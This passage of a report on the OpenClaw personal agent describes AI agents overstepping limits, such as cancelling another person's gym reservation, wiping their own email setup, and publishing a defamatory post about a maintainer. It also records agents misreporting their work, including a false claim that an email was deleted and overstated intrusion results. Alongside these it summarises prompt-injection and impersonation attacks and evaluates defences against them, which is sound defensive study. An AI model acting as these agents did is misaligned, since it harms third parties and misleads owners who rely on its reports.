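| Send data out | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Damage data or services | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Gain higher rights | 10 | 2 | 1 |
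| Get into a system | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Keep access | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Move to other machines | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepare tools for an attack | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Run malicious code | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **205** | **40** | **50** |

Scouting and exploring account for 26 of the successes with each model. Many of these requests are ordinary administration that an owner might well want done, such as showing a computer's network settings. The researchers count them because an intruder would use the same information to plan the next step. Without those two categories, 9% of the attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini and 15% with Kimi K2.5.

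The results for requests involving passwords and keys matter more to an owner. OpenClaw refused all 14 with GPT-5.4 mini but carried out four with Kimi K2.5, including a search of the owner's past commands for passwords.

Most of the cases are direct requests for something dangerous. They show what could happen if the wrong person can message the assistant, but provide little evidence about whether an email could hijack it. An allowlist of people who can message the assistant would keep out most of these attackers, but it would not stop an owner who wants to misuse it.

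Among the derived products, the attack success rate ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for Tencent's QClaw. The products used different models, so these rates don't reliably rank their harnesses. KimiClaw, Moonshot's hosted version of OpenClaw, can be better compared with OpenClaw itself because both were tested with Kimi K2.5. Attacks succeeded in 84 cases on KimiClaw and 50 on OpenClaw. KimiClaw carried out 8 of the 12 requests to move to other machines, while OpenClaw carried out one.

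Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. This is plausible, but the two may also have had different settings. KimiClaw did worse overall even though its web page blocks messages that name certain sensitive files. The whole study produced about 1,200 interactions for six products, so most cases probably ran only once on each, and small differences could be due to chance.

### A layer that asks for approval

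In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with six models on 47 attack scenarios, then again with an approval layer they had built. The layer checks each tool call before it runs. It lets known safe commands through, compares the rest with patterns typical of attacks, and gives each a risk level. In the strict setting used for the test, a person must approve calls of medium risk or higher, and the layer blocks them if nobody answers in time.

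| Model | Attacks blocked without the layer | Attacks blocked with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 47 (83.0%) | 43 (91.5%) |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68.1%) | 34 (72.3%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 (48.9%) | 31 (66.0%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (27.7%) | 15 (31.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23.4%) | 12 (25.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17.0%) | 9 (19.1%) |

The choice of model made far more difference than the defence layer. Without the layer, 156 attacks succeeded across the six models, and the layer stopped only 18 of them.

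One reason is that the layer asks for approval only when a tool call matches one of its rules for dangerous actions. It also checks each call separately, so an attack split into several innocent-looking steps may not match any rule. OpenClaw's built-in approvals can instead hold every command that isn't on an allowlist until the owner approves it. That should catch more attacks, but it would interrupt the owner much more often.

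Even the figure of 18 may be too optimistic. Shan and colleagues assume that a person would refuse each dangerous request, and they leave tests with real human approvers to future work. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, only 13.6% refused the dangerous command they were shown. Shan and colleagues also leave open how much the layer would interfere with ordinary work.

In the scenario closest to a hostile email, the researchers asked the assistant to summarise a file with hidden instructions to send out private data. With Claude and Qwen, the assistant ignored the instructions both with and without the layer. With Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek, it followed them in both cases. The results for GPT-5.3 Codex were mixed. One scenario can't provide a success rate, but this one is probably more relevant to an assistant that reads email than most of the other 46.

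The study's most alarming result is that OpenClaw blocked only 17% of "sandbox escapes", but this figure comes from just three scenarios. The sandbox was a folder that the assistant was supposed to stay in, and in the first round of tests nothing stopped it from leaving. The result suggests that models often don't treat a request for a file outside their folder as suspicious, but it doesn't show that containers or virtual machines fail.

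The two studies also show how much the success rate depends on the choice of attacks. Against OpenClaw running Kimi K2.5, 24% of attacks succeeded in Wang and colleagues' test and 72% in Shan and colleagues'.

### ClawKeeper

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of defence for OpenClaw. The first is a set of safety rules in the text the model reads. The second is a plugin that logs what the assistant does, looks for known threats and checks important settings files for unexpected changes. The third, called the Watcher, is a separate OpenClaw agent that follows the session and can make the assistant pause and ask the owner for confirmation.

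The defence ClawKeeper blocked 123 of 140 attacks (88%) in a test on OpenClaw running the model GLM-5. The test used 20 attacks of each of seven kinds, including prompt injection, malicious skills and attempts to obtain credentials, and two people judged each result. ClawKeeper blocked 17 or 18 attacks of each kind. Seven existing security tools blocked between 45% and 70% of the attacks they were designed for, and none covered more than three of the seven kinds.

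These results are promising, but the comparison doesn't include OpenClaw without any added defence, so it is unclear how many of the 123 attacks GLM-5 would have refused anyway. ClawKeeper's developers also built the set of attacks, which might favour their system.

An attacker who hijacks the assistant might get it to remove a safety skill that runs inside it. The Watcher avoids this weakness by running as a separate process that the assistant can't uninstall. It also updates its notes as it encounters attacks. Its success rate rose from about 90% to 95% over 100 new cases, although these were of the same seven kinds as the earlier ones.

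Using a second agent has drawbacks. Running the Watcher on the owner's computer takes about as much computing power as running a second OpenClaw. Running it on a remote server means sending the owner's session, including private emails, to that server. The Watcher also reads material from the session it is checking, so a hostile email could presumably be written to mislead both agents. The tests used only attacks, so they don't measure how often ClawKeeper would interrupt an ordinary errand.

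### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In all three studies, the researchers prepared the attacks in advance. A real attacker can read the assistant's refusal, or notice that nothing happened, and write a different message.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original studies had reported success rates near zero. A good score against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

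Newer studies are starting to automate this kind of attack. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) describes a shift from fixed tests to systems that improve their own attacks, and tests the security of the memory, skills and files around OpenClaw. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) also automates the search for weaknesses in such agents.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a two-week test in early 2026, in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. The researchers could reach the agents by email and through the chat service Discord, and could change their approach as they went. Each agent had an owner, a memory, unrestricted shell access and its own virtual machine. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

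The agents did most of what strangers asked as long as it didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number, bank details and medical information unredacted.

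A researcher impersonated an agent's owner by copying the owner's display name. The agent noticed the different account in the channel where it had already talked with the researcher, but it accepted the name in a new private channel. It then deleted its own memory and settings files and gave the impostor administrative access.

In some failures, the agent's action was out of proportion to the request. After one agent agreed to keep a researcher's secret, the researcher asked it to delete the email that contained the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the email provider's server, and the owner had to set up the agent's email again.

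The same agent had published six researchers' names without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy the agent offered. The agent then deleted names from its memory, showed the researcher some of its files and agreed to leave the Discord server. It also stopped answering other people until its owner told it to stay.

Other failures used up the owner's resources. Two agents told to respond to each other kept talking for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Some agents answered simple requests by starting background jobs with no stopping condition. Ten emails with large attachments filled one mail server.

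One agent saved a link to a set of rules that a researcher could edit. The researcher later added rules, and the agent followed them. It tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the Discord server. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as an agent's owner got it to email everyone on its contact list a false accusation against a fictional person.

A different kind of failure came from the company providing the model, Moonshot. Its service repeatedly cut off an agent's answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and showed the user only "unknown error".

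The agents also resisted many attacks. One recognised malicious instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and ignored more than 14 versions of a fake administrator command. Agents refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored emails. Two agents rejected a claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but their reasoning was poor, because they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been taken over.

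The study doesn't give a success rate, because the researchers wanted to show what could go wrong and didn't record every failed attempt. It does show why adaptation matters, since several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found a way that worked.

### Steinberger's reply

On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger mainly objects that the study used unsafe settings, including administrator rights, and that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. The researchers have since added a short note saying that guardrails were disabled, but he complains that the headlines didn't change.

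He is right that the design explains many of the failures. If the agents had accepted Discord messages only from their owners' accounts, the impostor and the researcher with the complaint would have failed. Some of the agents also had administrator rights, which an ordinary owner has no reason to grant.

His complaint about the lack of a sandbox is weaker. The researchers didn't use OpenClaw's own sandbox, but they ran every agent in an isolated virtual machine. That protected their personal computers but couldn't protect the email accounts they had given the agents.

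Several failures could happen even if the owner shares the assistant with nobody. The assistant could falsely report that it has deleted an email, and a simple request could leave a background job running for months. Large attachments can fill a mailbox regardless of the rules for chat messages. The agents in the study also answered routine emails without asking, which many owners want. Anyone who has such an assistant's address can send it requests.

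AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, a summary of a talk by Steinberger, suggests that he accepts much of this. He calls Willison's "lethal trifecta" a risk built into all powerful agents and recommends that a personal agent take instructions only from its owner. This is the right aim, but an allowlist of senders can't enforce it when the assistant reads a stranger's email.

### What the model companies report

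AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested its safety. Several of these cards now include success rates for prompt injection attacks.

Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that attack success depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A personal assistant that browses websites is closer to the second setting.

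Anthropic's later models seem to be harder to hijack. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June system card, reports that in coding tests, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8. The rate for Opus 4.6 was 0% in February, but probably because the test was easier, not because the model was safer, so rates from different system cards are hard to compare.

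The security company Gray Swan runs its own injection benchmark. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet on it. This is better evidence than a test designed by Anthropic alone, though Anthropic chose to publish the result.

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developers' instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, hidden in material such as emails and web pages, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another model in the series. The indirect rate matters more to an assistant's owner, because an attack in a stranger's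 email is indirect.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a part about the model's general behaviour, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. That caution also applies to injection tests.

In the test by Shan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions in the file. That is a reason for caution about Google's models, but a single scenario can't show how often this would happen, and Google has released newer models since.

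These company results don't measure the risk of using a model in OpenClaw. The companies choose the tools, instructions and safeguards for their tests, while an OpenClaw owner may give the agent a memory, a dozen skills and access to a full mailbox. For example, Zhang and colleagues' memory attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 49 of 56 attempts.

### How a low rate adds up

Suppose each hostile email has a 0.5% chance of hijacking an assistant, and the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that 100 emails all fail is then 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%.

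The table below applies the same calculation to other rates. The lowest and highest rates are OpenAI's results for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |

These figures can be far too high because real attempts are often correlated: a model that resists one attack will often resist a similar one. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts were independent, eight would have given a 79% chance of at least one success, but the test took 200 to reach about that level. This is probably because the model was easy to hijack in some situations and very hard to hijack in others.

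In an extreme case, a model might always fall for one of 200 kinds of email and never for the others. The average success rate would be 0.5%, but an attacker who kept resending an email that had failed would never succeed.

Correlation can also help the attacker, because an email that hijacks one assistant may well work on others with the same model and harness. OpenClaw is free, so an attacker can test emails on a private copy and send only one that works. The average success rate in a test is therefore a poor guide to the risk for owners who receive that email.

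Most owners will never receive hundreds of carefully written attacks. But an attacker can try with little effort, and an assistant that checks its mail every hour provides many chances.

### A reader without tools

Some defences try to limit what an attacker can achieve even if the model follows hostile text. One is to have a separate model with no tools read untrusted material. OpenClaw recommends this but leaves the owner to set it up.

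In the dentist example, the reader would receive the clinic's email and pass a summary to the main assistant. If the email told it to forward the owner's bank letters, the reader couldn't, because it has no way to send anything. The summary is still a weak point because the reader might include the hostile instruction in it. The harness can reduce this risk by accepting only a few fixed details, such as a date, a time and an address, though it could still accept a false address.

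How much less useful this makes the assistant depends on the task. The main assistant can move an appointment with just a date and an address, but it has to read a long letter to write a thoughtful reply. The reader that summarises emails also offers no protection if the main assistant can open the original whenever the summary seems incomplete.

### CaMeL

CaMeL is a stricter version of the same idea. It uses two models and a program that controls the flow of information between them. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

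The first model sees only the owner's request and writes the plan as a short computer program. For the dentist errand, the plan might be to find the appointment, get the clinic's address from its latest email, and send a message there. The second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address.

The controlling program carries out the plan and records where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it checks this record against a set of rules. A rule might allow the assistant to send private information only to an address that the owner supplied or that is in the owner's contacts. If the address came from a stranger's email, the program can block the message or ask the owner.

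A hostile email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is, so it should also hold against attackers who adapt. But the email can still supply false information. If no rule covers the clinic's opening hours, the assistant may rely on whatever hours the email lists.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. An assistant using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% without the defence. That is a small loss for such strong protection, but the tasks were mostly well defined. An owner who says "deal with whatever the school has sent" is asking the assistant to read the email and then decide what to do, and CaMeL's planner can't read the email.

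Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules, and strict rules could produce many approval requests. The researchers released CaMeL as a research prototype, not as an assistant that people can install.

### The Rule of Two

Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025. The rule says that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
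- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developers need some other reliable way to check them. Shapira and colleagues cite the rule as an acknowledgement that models can't reliably tell whose instructions they are reading.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property is broader. For example, it covers an assistant that can delete emails but can't send them.

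The dentist errand needs all three properties, so the owner would have to approve the email to the clinic. A daily summary of the owner's mail needs only the first two and could run unsupervised if the assistant had no way to act. Splitting an errand across sessions works only if hostile text can't pass from one to the next, and OpenClaw's shared memory makes that hard to guarantee.

This is a design rule for agents, so it has no success rate of its own. Its protection depends on how well the harness enforces the limits and how carefully the owner checks approval requests. Meta's Muse partly follows the rule because it asks before sending an email or making a purchase. OpenClaw's default setup doesn't, because an assistant connected to a mailbox can read strangers' messages, search private ones and send replies without asking.

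### A second model that reviews actions

In the most widely used of the four designs, a reviewing model checks each proposed action and decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the owner. Claude Code, Muse and OpenClaw all have a version of this, though OpenClaw's is optional. Owners who run OpenClaw with OpenAI's Codex can use a similar reviewer called Guardian, according to OpenClaw.

The best measurement comes from Anthropic's study of coding sessions, in which the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. ClawKeeper's Watcher blocked a similar share of a different set of attacks. At either rate, roughly one attack in ten would get through, and an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed.

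A reviewer is also better at judging some actions than others. It can see that a command to delete every file is dangerous whatever the owner asked for, but it can spot a false address on an ordinary-looking email to a clinic only if it knows the real one. If it reads the stranger's email to find out, it is exposed to the same hostile text as the assistant. Developers can limit the reviewer to the owner's request and the proposed action, which makes it harder to mislead but gives it less information.

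## How do these assistants harm people other than their owners?

Defences against prompt injection and software flaws mainly protect the owner. Jin and colleagues distinguish threats to an agent from threats through the agent, in which its tools are used to harm someone else. That person hasn't installed the assistant, can't change its settings and may not know that an assistant was involved.

### Dating profiles on MoltMatch

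MoltMatch is a dating site where AI agents look for partners for their owners. Programmers built the first version in early 2026, when Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, was attracting a lot of attention. The company Nectar AI then made its own version.

The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California who set up OpenClaw to explore what it could do. He told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. The assistant created a profile for him on Nectar AI's site and began screening possible dates. Luo said he was looking for love, but he hadn't asked the assistant to do this, and the profile didn't show who he really was.

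Luo's instruction was so broad that it arguably covered creating a dating profile. He had no matches when AFP reported the story, so the profile may not have misled anyone. But if he had matched with someone, that person could have decided whether to meet him based on a description he had never approved.

Another profile on the site had a clearer victim: June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, whose photos appeared under the name "June Wu". The profile had nine matches and was the third "most wanted". Chong told AFP that she had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She felt "very vulnerable" and wanted the profile taken down.

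AFP didn't establish who made the profile or what that person had asked an agent to do. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used Chong's photos. He pointed out that the dating site only lets agents swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, a person stole the photos and the agent only used them. Nectar AI and X didn't respond to AFP. AFP checked only the top profiles, so nobody knows how many others used a stranger's photos.

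### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, used OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to get places in popular gym classes that filled up fast. He described the result in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, on the website of Affinda, an AI company. The story spread in August 2026 after the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it.

Bird asked the assistant to book a class, and it found a flaw that let it reserve places months earlier than the gym allowed. He was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the assistant could move him up. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the assistant tested the booking system, discovered that it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

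Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes the victim as a participant in the class, but it quotes a message from the assistant that refers to "waitlist position #1", so the person lost a place on the waitlist rather than in the class. Bird moved up only from fourth to third.

He had asked whether something was possible. A human assistant who noticed the flaw could have told him about it without using it. OpenClaw instead caused the harm by testing the flaw on a real person's reservation.

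Most of the evidence for all this comes from Bird. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists two reports, his own post and the ABC's story. The date is disputed. The database gives 30 April 2026, while Sharma places the incident a week before Anthropic reported that Claude had compromised three real organisations. April is more likely, because Bird's post discusses Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, which came that month.

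The security company Aikido later tested whether an assistant would behave this way. It built an imitation gym website with the same two flaws and held ten conversations with OpenClaw running Opus 4.6, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). The researchers never told the assistant to exploit a flaw. It got around the limit on early bookings in nine conversations, five times after the first message. In two, it cancelled another (invented) member's reservation.

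Two cancellations in ten conversations are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Aikido also ran the model with extended reasoning turned off, and the researchers expected more refusals with it on. Still, the test makes Bird's story considerably more believable. Anthropic had warned in the model's system card that Opus 4.6 could be "overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking first.

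The gym's software provider could have prevented both problems. In Aikido's imitation, only the web page enforced the limit on early bookings, so a program that contacted the server directly could ignore it. The server also didn't check that the person cancelling a reservation owned it. OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance, ranks missing ownership checks first among API risks.

Bird had fewer good options. A sandbox would have had to let the assistant reach the booking system. An approval request before the cancellation might have helped, but only if the request made clear that the reservation belonged to someone else.

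### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and replied to him with a link to it (Willison, 2026).

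The agent's post was a personal attack on Shambaugh, about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls it defamatory and says the agent's posts contained obvious fabrications. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it often. The operator supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first.

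The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the sentences around it suggest that a "not" is missing. After people complained, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the post appeared. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who found the apology half-hearted.

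The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training.

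OpenClaw's standard version of this file invites the assistant to revise it. The operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself. It had also read other agents' posts on Moltbook.

It is still unclear how much the agent did unprompted. Shambaugh used public GitHub data to show that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody ordered the post, because the operator could have ordered it with one private message that left no trace on GitHub.

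Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are personal estimates, but he also gives evidence against the explanation he favours. For example, the operator can't be verified and could have made up the personality file.

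The operator had sensibly run the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with separate accounts, which kept their own personal data out of its reach. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent still had a blog and a GitHub account. Requiring approval before each post would have given the operator a chance to stop it, but an operator who habitually answered "you respond, dont ask me" might have approved the post without reading it.

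Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, and he warns that "the next thousand people won't be ready". He knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had already removed his personal information from the sites that sell it, and could spend hours that day writing a reply.

Even he then faced a second set of falsehoods, when the news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article with made-up quotes attributed to him. Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had invented them because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI tools. Ars Technica admitted that AI had produced the quotes, and its reporter apologised. MJ Rathbun had no part in the article, but the episode shows how quickly false statements about a person can multiply once several people rely on AI to write about them.

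### Deliberate misuse

The best evidence on deliberate misuse concerns coding agents and chatbots. Few well-documented cases involve an owner setting out to harm others with a personal assistant, and the profile with June Chong's photos may be the closest example.

**Intrusion** is the best documented of these harms. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped choose what to steal and wrote the ransom demands.

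Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

Both cases involved a coding agent, but home-made assistants such as Hopper run on the same program.

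In the same August report, Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped people write messages for **romance scams**. A person still ran each scam, so the bot was closer to a chatbot than to an assistant acting on its own.

**Spam** doesn't require an agent either. In April 2025, the security company SentinelOne described AkiraBot, a program that used an OpenAI model to write a different advertisement for each website it targeted. AkiraBot had posted these ads to at least 80,000 sites through contact forms and chat windows. OpenAI disabled the program's API key.

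Agents can also burden volunteers with large amounts of code to review, even when no one intends harm. According to PC Gamer, matplotlib's volunteers were already dealing with a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code. People had copied some of it from chatbots and agents had submitted some themselves, and the volunteers had to read it all.

**Harassment and impersonation** have reached the courts. In a federal case in Massachusetts, a man admitted in 2025 to stalking a university professor for years. Prosecutors said he had set up chatbots on public websites that posed as her and gave strangers her home address. These chatbots endangered her even though they could only hold conversations.

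The shortage of cases involving OpenClaw is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because victims see an email or a fake profile but not the software that produced it. People recognised MJ Rathbun as an OpenClaw agent partly because its GitHub profile displayed the crab and lobster symbols popular with OpenClaw users, which a fraudster would presumably leave out.

### What can stop a malicious owner?

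Approvals and allowlists don't help against a malicious owner, who controls both. The remaining safeguards are the model's refusals, monitoring by the company that provides the model, and limits set by the websites the assistant uses. Their strength depends on who runs the model and the harness.

| Safeguard | Hosted model with the owner's own harness | Open-weight model on the owner's computer | Company-run assistant |
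|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals | The owner can't retrain them away but can switch models | The owner can retrain the model to refuse less | The company chooses the model and its main instructions |
| Monitoring and bans | The model company sees the text sent to its model and can close the account | No outside company sees the text | The company can see both text and actions, and can stop the assistant |
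| Limits set by websites | Apply | Apply | Apply, and the website can also complain to the company |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If the owner rents a server from a company that runs such a model for customers, that company may be able to monitor the model's use, so the second column applies only to models running on the owner's own machine.

**Refusals** stop some misuse, but Shan and colleagues found that models differ widely in what they refuse, so a malicious owner can look for one that will comply. Owners can also disguise their purpose. The group behind the espionage campaign told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

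In other cases, the owner's request is harmless. Bird asked about a gym class, and MJ Rathbun's operator asked for bug fixes. A model that judges only the request would find no reason to refuse, so to prevent the harm it would also have to recognise that its own next step is harmful.

**Monitoring** can catch misuse that refusals miss, because a company can look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic found both Claude Code campaigns this way and banned the accounts, but by then the criminal had targeted 17 organisations. A banned user can also try to open another account or switch to another company's model.

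An owner can easily weaken this safeguard, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. According to Shambaugh, the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. OpenClaw makes switching easy, and many owners do it just to save money. A company might therefore see a request for information about a programmer but not the blog post that another company's model wrote with that information.

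When the model runs locally, nobody outside the home can monitor its text. Shambaugh argues that the big AI companies' safeguards won't help against open models on personal computers, which he says are already widespread. But the owner still needs a phone number, an email account or a website login to reach a victim, and the companies that provide those can shut them off.

Malicious owners have the least opportunity to harm others with company-run assistants. OpenAI and Meta could presumably notice a Dots or Muse account that writes to hundreds of strangers, regardless of which model handled each message. But an honest owner's private errands are open to the same inspection.

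Websites can protect people no matter which assistant or model the owner uses. If the gym's server had checked who owned each reservation, it would have blocked the request whether it came from Bird's assistant, a local model or a person typing it by hand. Limits on how many messages a new account can send also work regardless of the sender.

These limits cover only what the website's operators thought to restrict. MoltMatch allowed agents only four kinds of action, but that didn't stop someone from using Chong's photos. Matplotlib's rule about human contributors kept the agent's code out, but the agent published its attack elsewhere. Small organisations may also lack the staff to find their own flaws. Strict rules against automation would block harmless assistants along with harmful ones.

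### Do assistants give criminals anything new?

Criminals could already send spam, break into websites and impersonate people. Intel 471's *How AI and the human advantage beat tomorrow's threats* argues that no criminal operation has yet been fully autonomous and that attackers still use familiar methods, such as stealing passwords and deceiving people. Intel 471 sells information about cyber threats, so it has no obvious interest in playing them down.

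Insurance Business' *Mythos may not be an evil AI hacker* quotes one interviewee's estimate, based on experience, that more than 95% of incidents follow an old pattern in which one human tricks another. The estimate is for cybercrime in general, not personal assistants.

An assistant is also a poor tool for some crimes. A spammer who wants to send the same message to a million addresses can use a simple program that costs almost nothing to run and never does anything else. An assistant has to read and write text at every step, and it may refuse, make mistakes or cost a lot to run.

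But old methods can do more harm when they take less work. The interviewee behind the 95% estimate also said that AI makes confidence tricks faster and more convincing. A fraudster who must read and answer each victim's messages can handle only a limited number of victims at once. An assistant that remembers every conversation and answers at any hour could greatly raise that limit. Intel 471 itself warns that OpenClaw could become a "force multiplier" for fraud and other crimes.

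The evidence that these assistants give attackers skills they lack is stronger. Anthropic's August 2025 report described someone who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have built the ransomware's main parts without Claude. That is a company's assessment of a coding model, but Aikido's test suggests that OpenClaw can also supply such skills. The assistant found and used a flaw in nine of ten conversations, although nobody had asked it to look for one.

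A competent attacker would also have found the gym's basic flaw, but few would spend their limited time on a gym's waiting list. Assistants make it practical to exploit minor flaws in places that were never worth a skilled person's effort. An article in the security magazine CSO similarly argues that ordinary flaws in the world's many insecure APIs are a more immediate danger than AI systems escaping from their developers, according to the AI-generated summary in ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026).

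The argument that little has changed is most convincing for skilled criminals and mass spam, and least convincing for personal attacks by people with little skill or time. Before 2026, someone who wanted to smear a stranger had to research the target, write the article and publish it. The agent MJ Rathbun did all of this within hours of a rejected code change, while its operator typed a few words at a time, and its target, Shambaugh, spent hours on his first reply.

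## Who is answerable, and what have authorities done?

When an assistant harms someone, several people and companies may have contributed, and most of them have disclaimed responsibility in advance.

### A wrong ticket and a leaked letter

Suppose an owner asks OpenClaw to book a flight home on Friday, but it buys a non-refundable ticket for Saturday. The assistant runs on a rented server and uses a carelessly written mail skill. A week later, it follows instructions in a malicious email and forwards the owner's bank letters to a stranger, along with a message containing a friend's medical details.

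| Party | Control over the purchase | Control over the leak | What its terms usually exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The request, the card and the approval settings | Which mailbox and skills the assistant has | Nothing, because the owner accepts everyone else's terms |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | What the software does by default without asking | The default permissions and the speed of fixes | All warranties and liability |
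| Skill author | Any instructions for booking flights | The instructions for handling mail | The same, if the skill has a typical open-source licence |
| Hosting company | Almost nothing | The server's security and sometimes its updates | Losses above a fixed sum or recent fees |
| Model provider | How reliably the model gets the date right | How well the model resists hostile text | Errors in the output and losses above a cap |
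| Airline or mail service | The confirmation page and refund rules | What a login allows | Actions taken through the customer's own login |

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, common in free software, which provides the code "as is" and excludes liability for any damages. Model companies' terms are a little less absolute. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. Consumer law in many countries overrides some of these exclusions.

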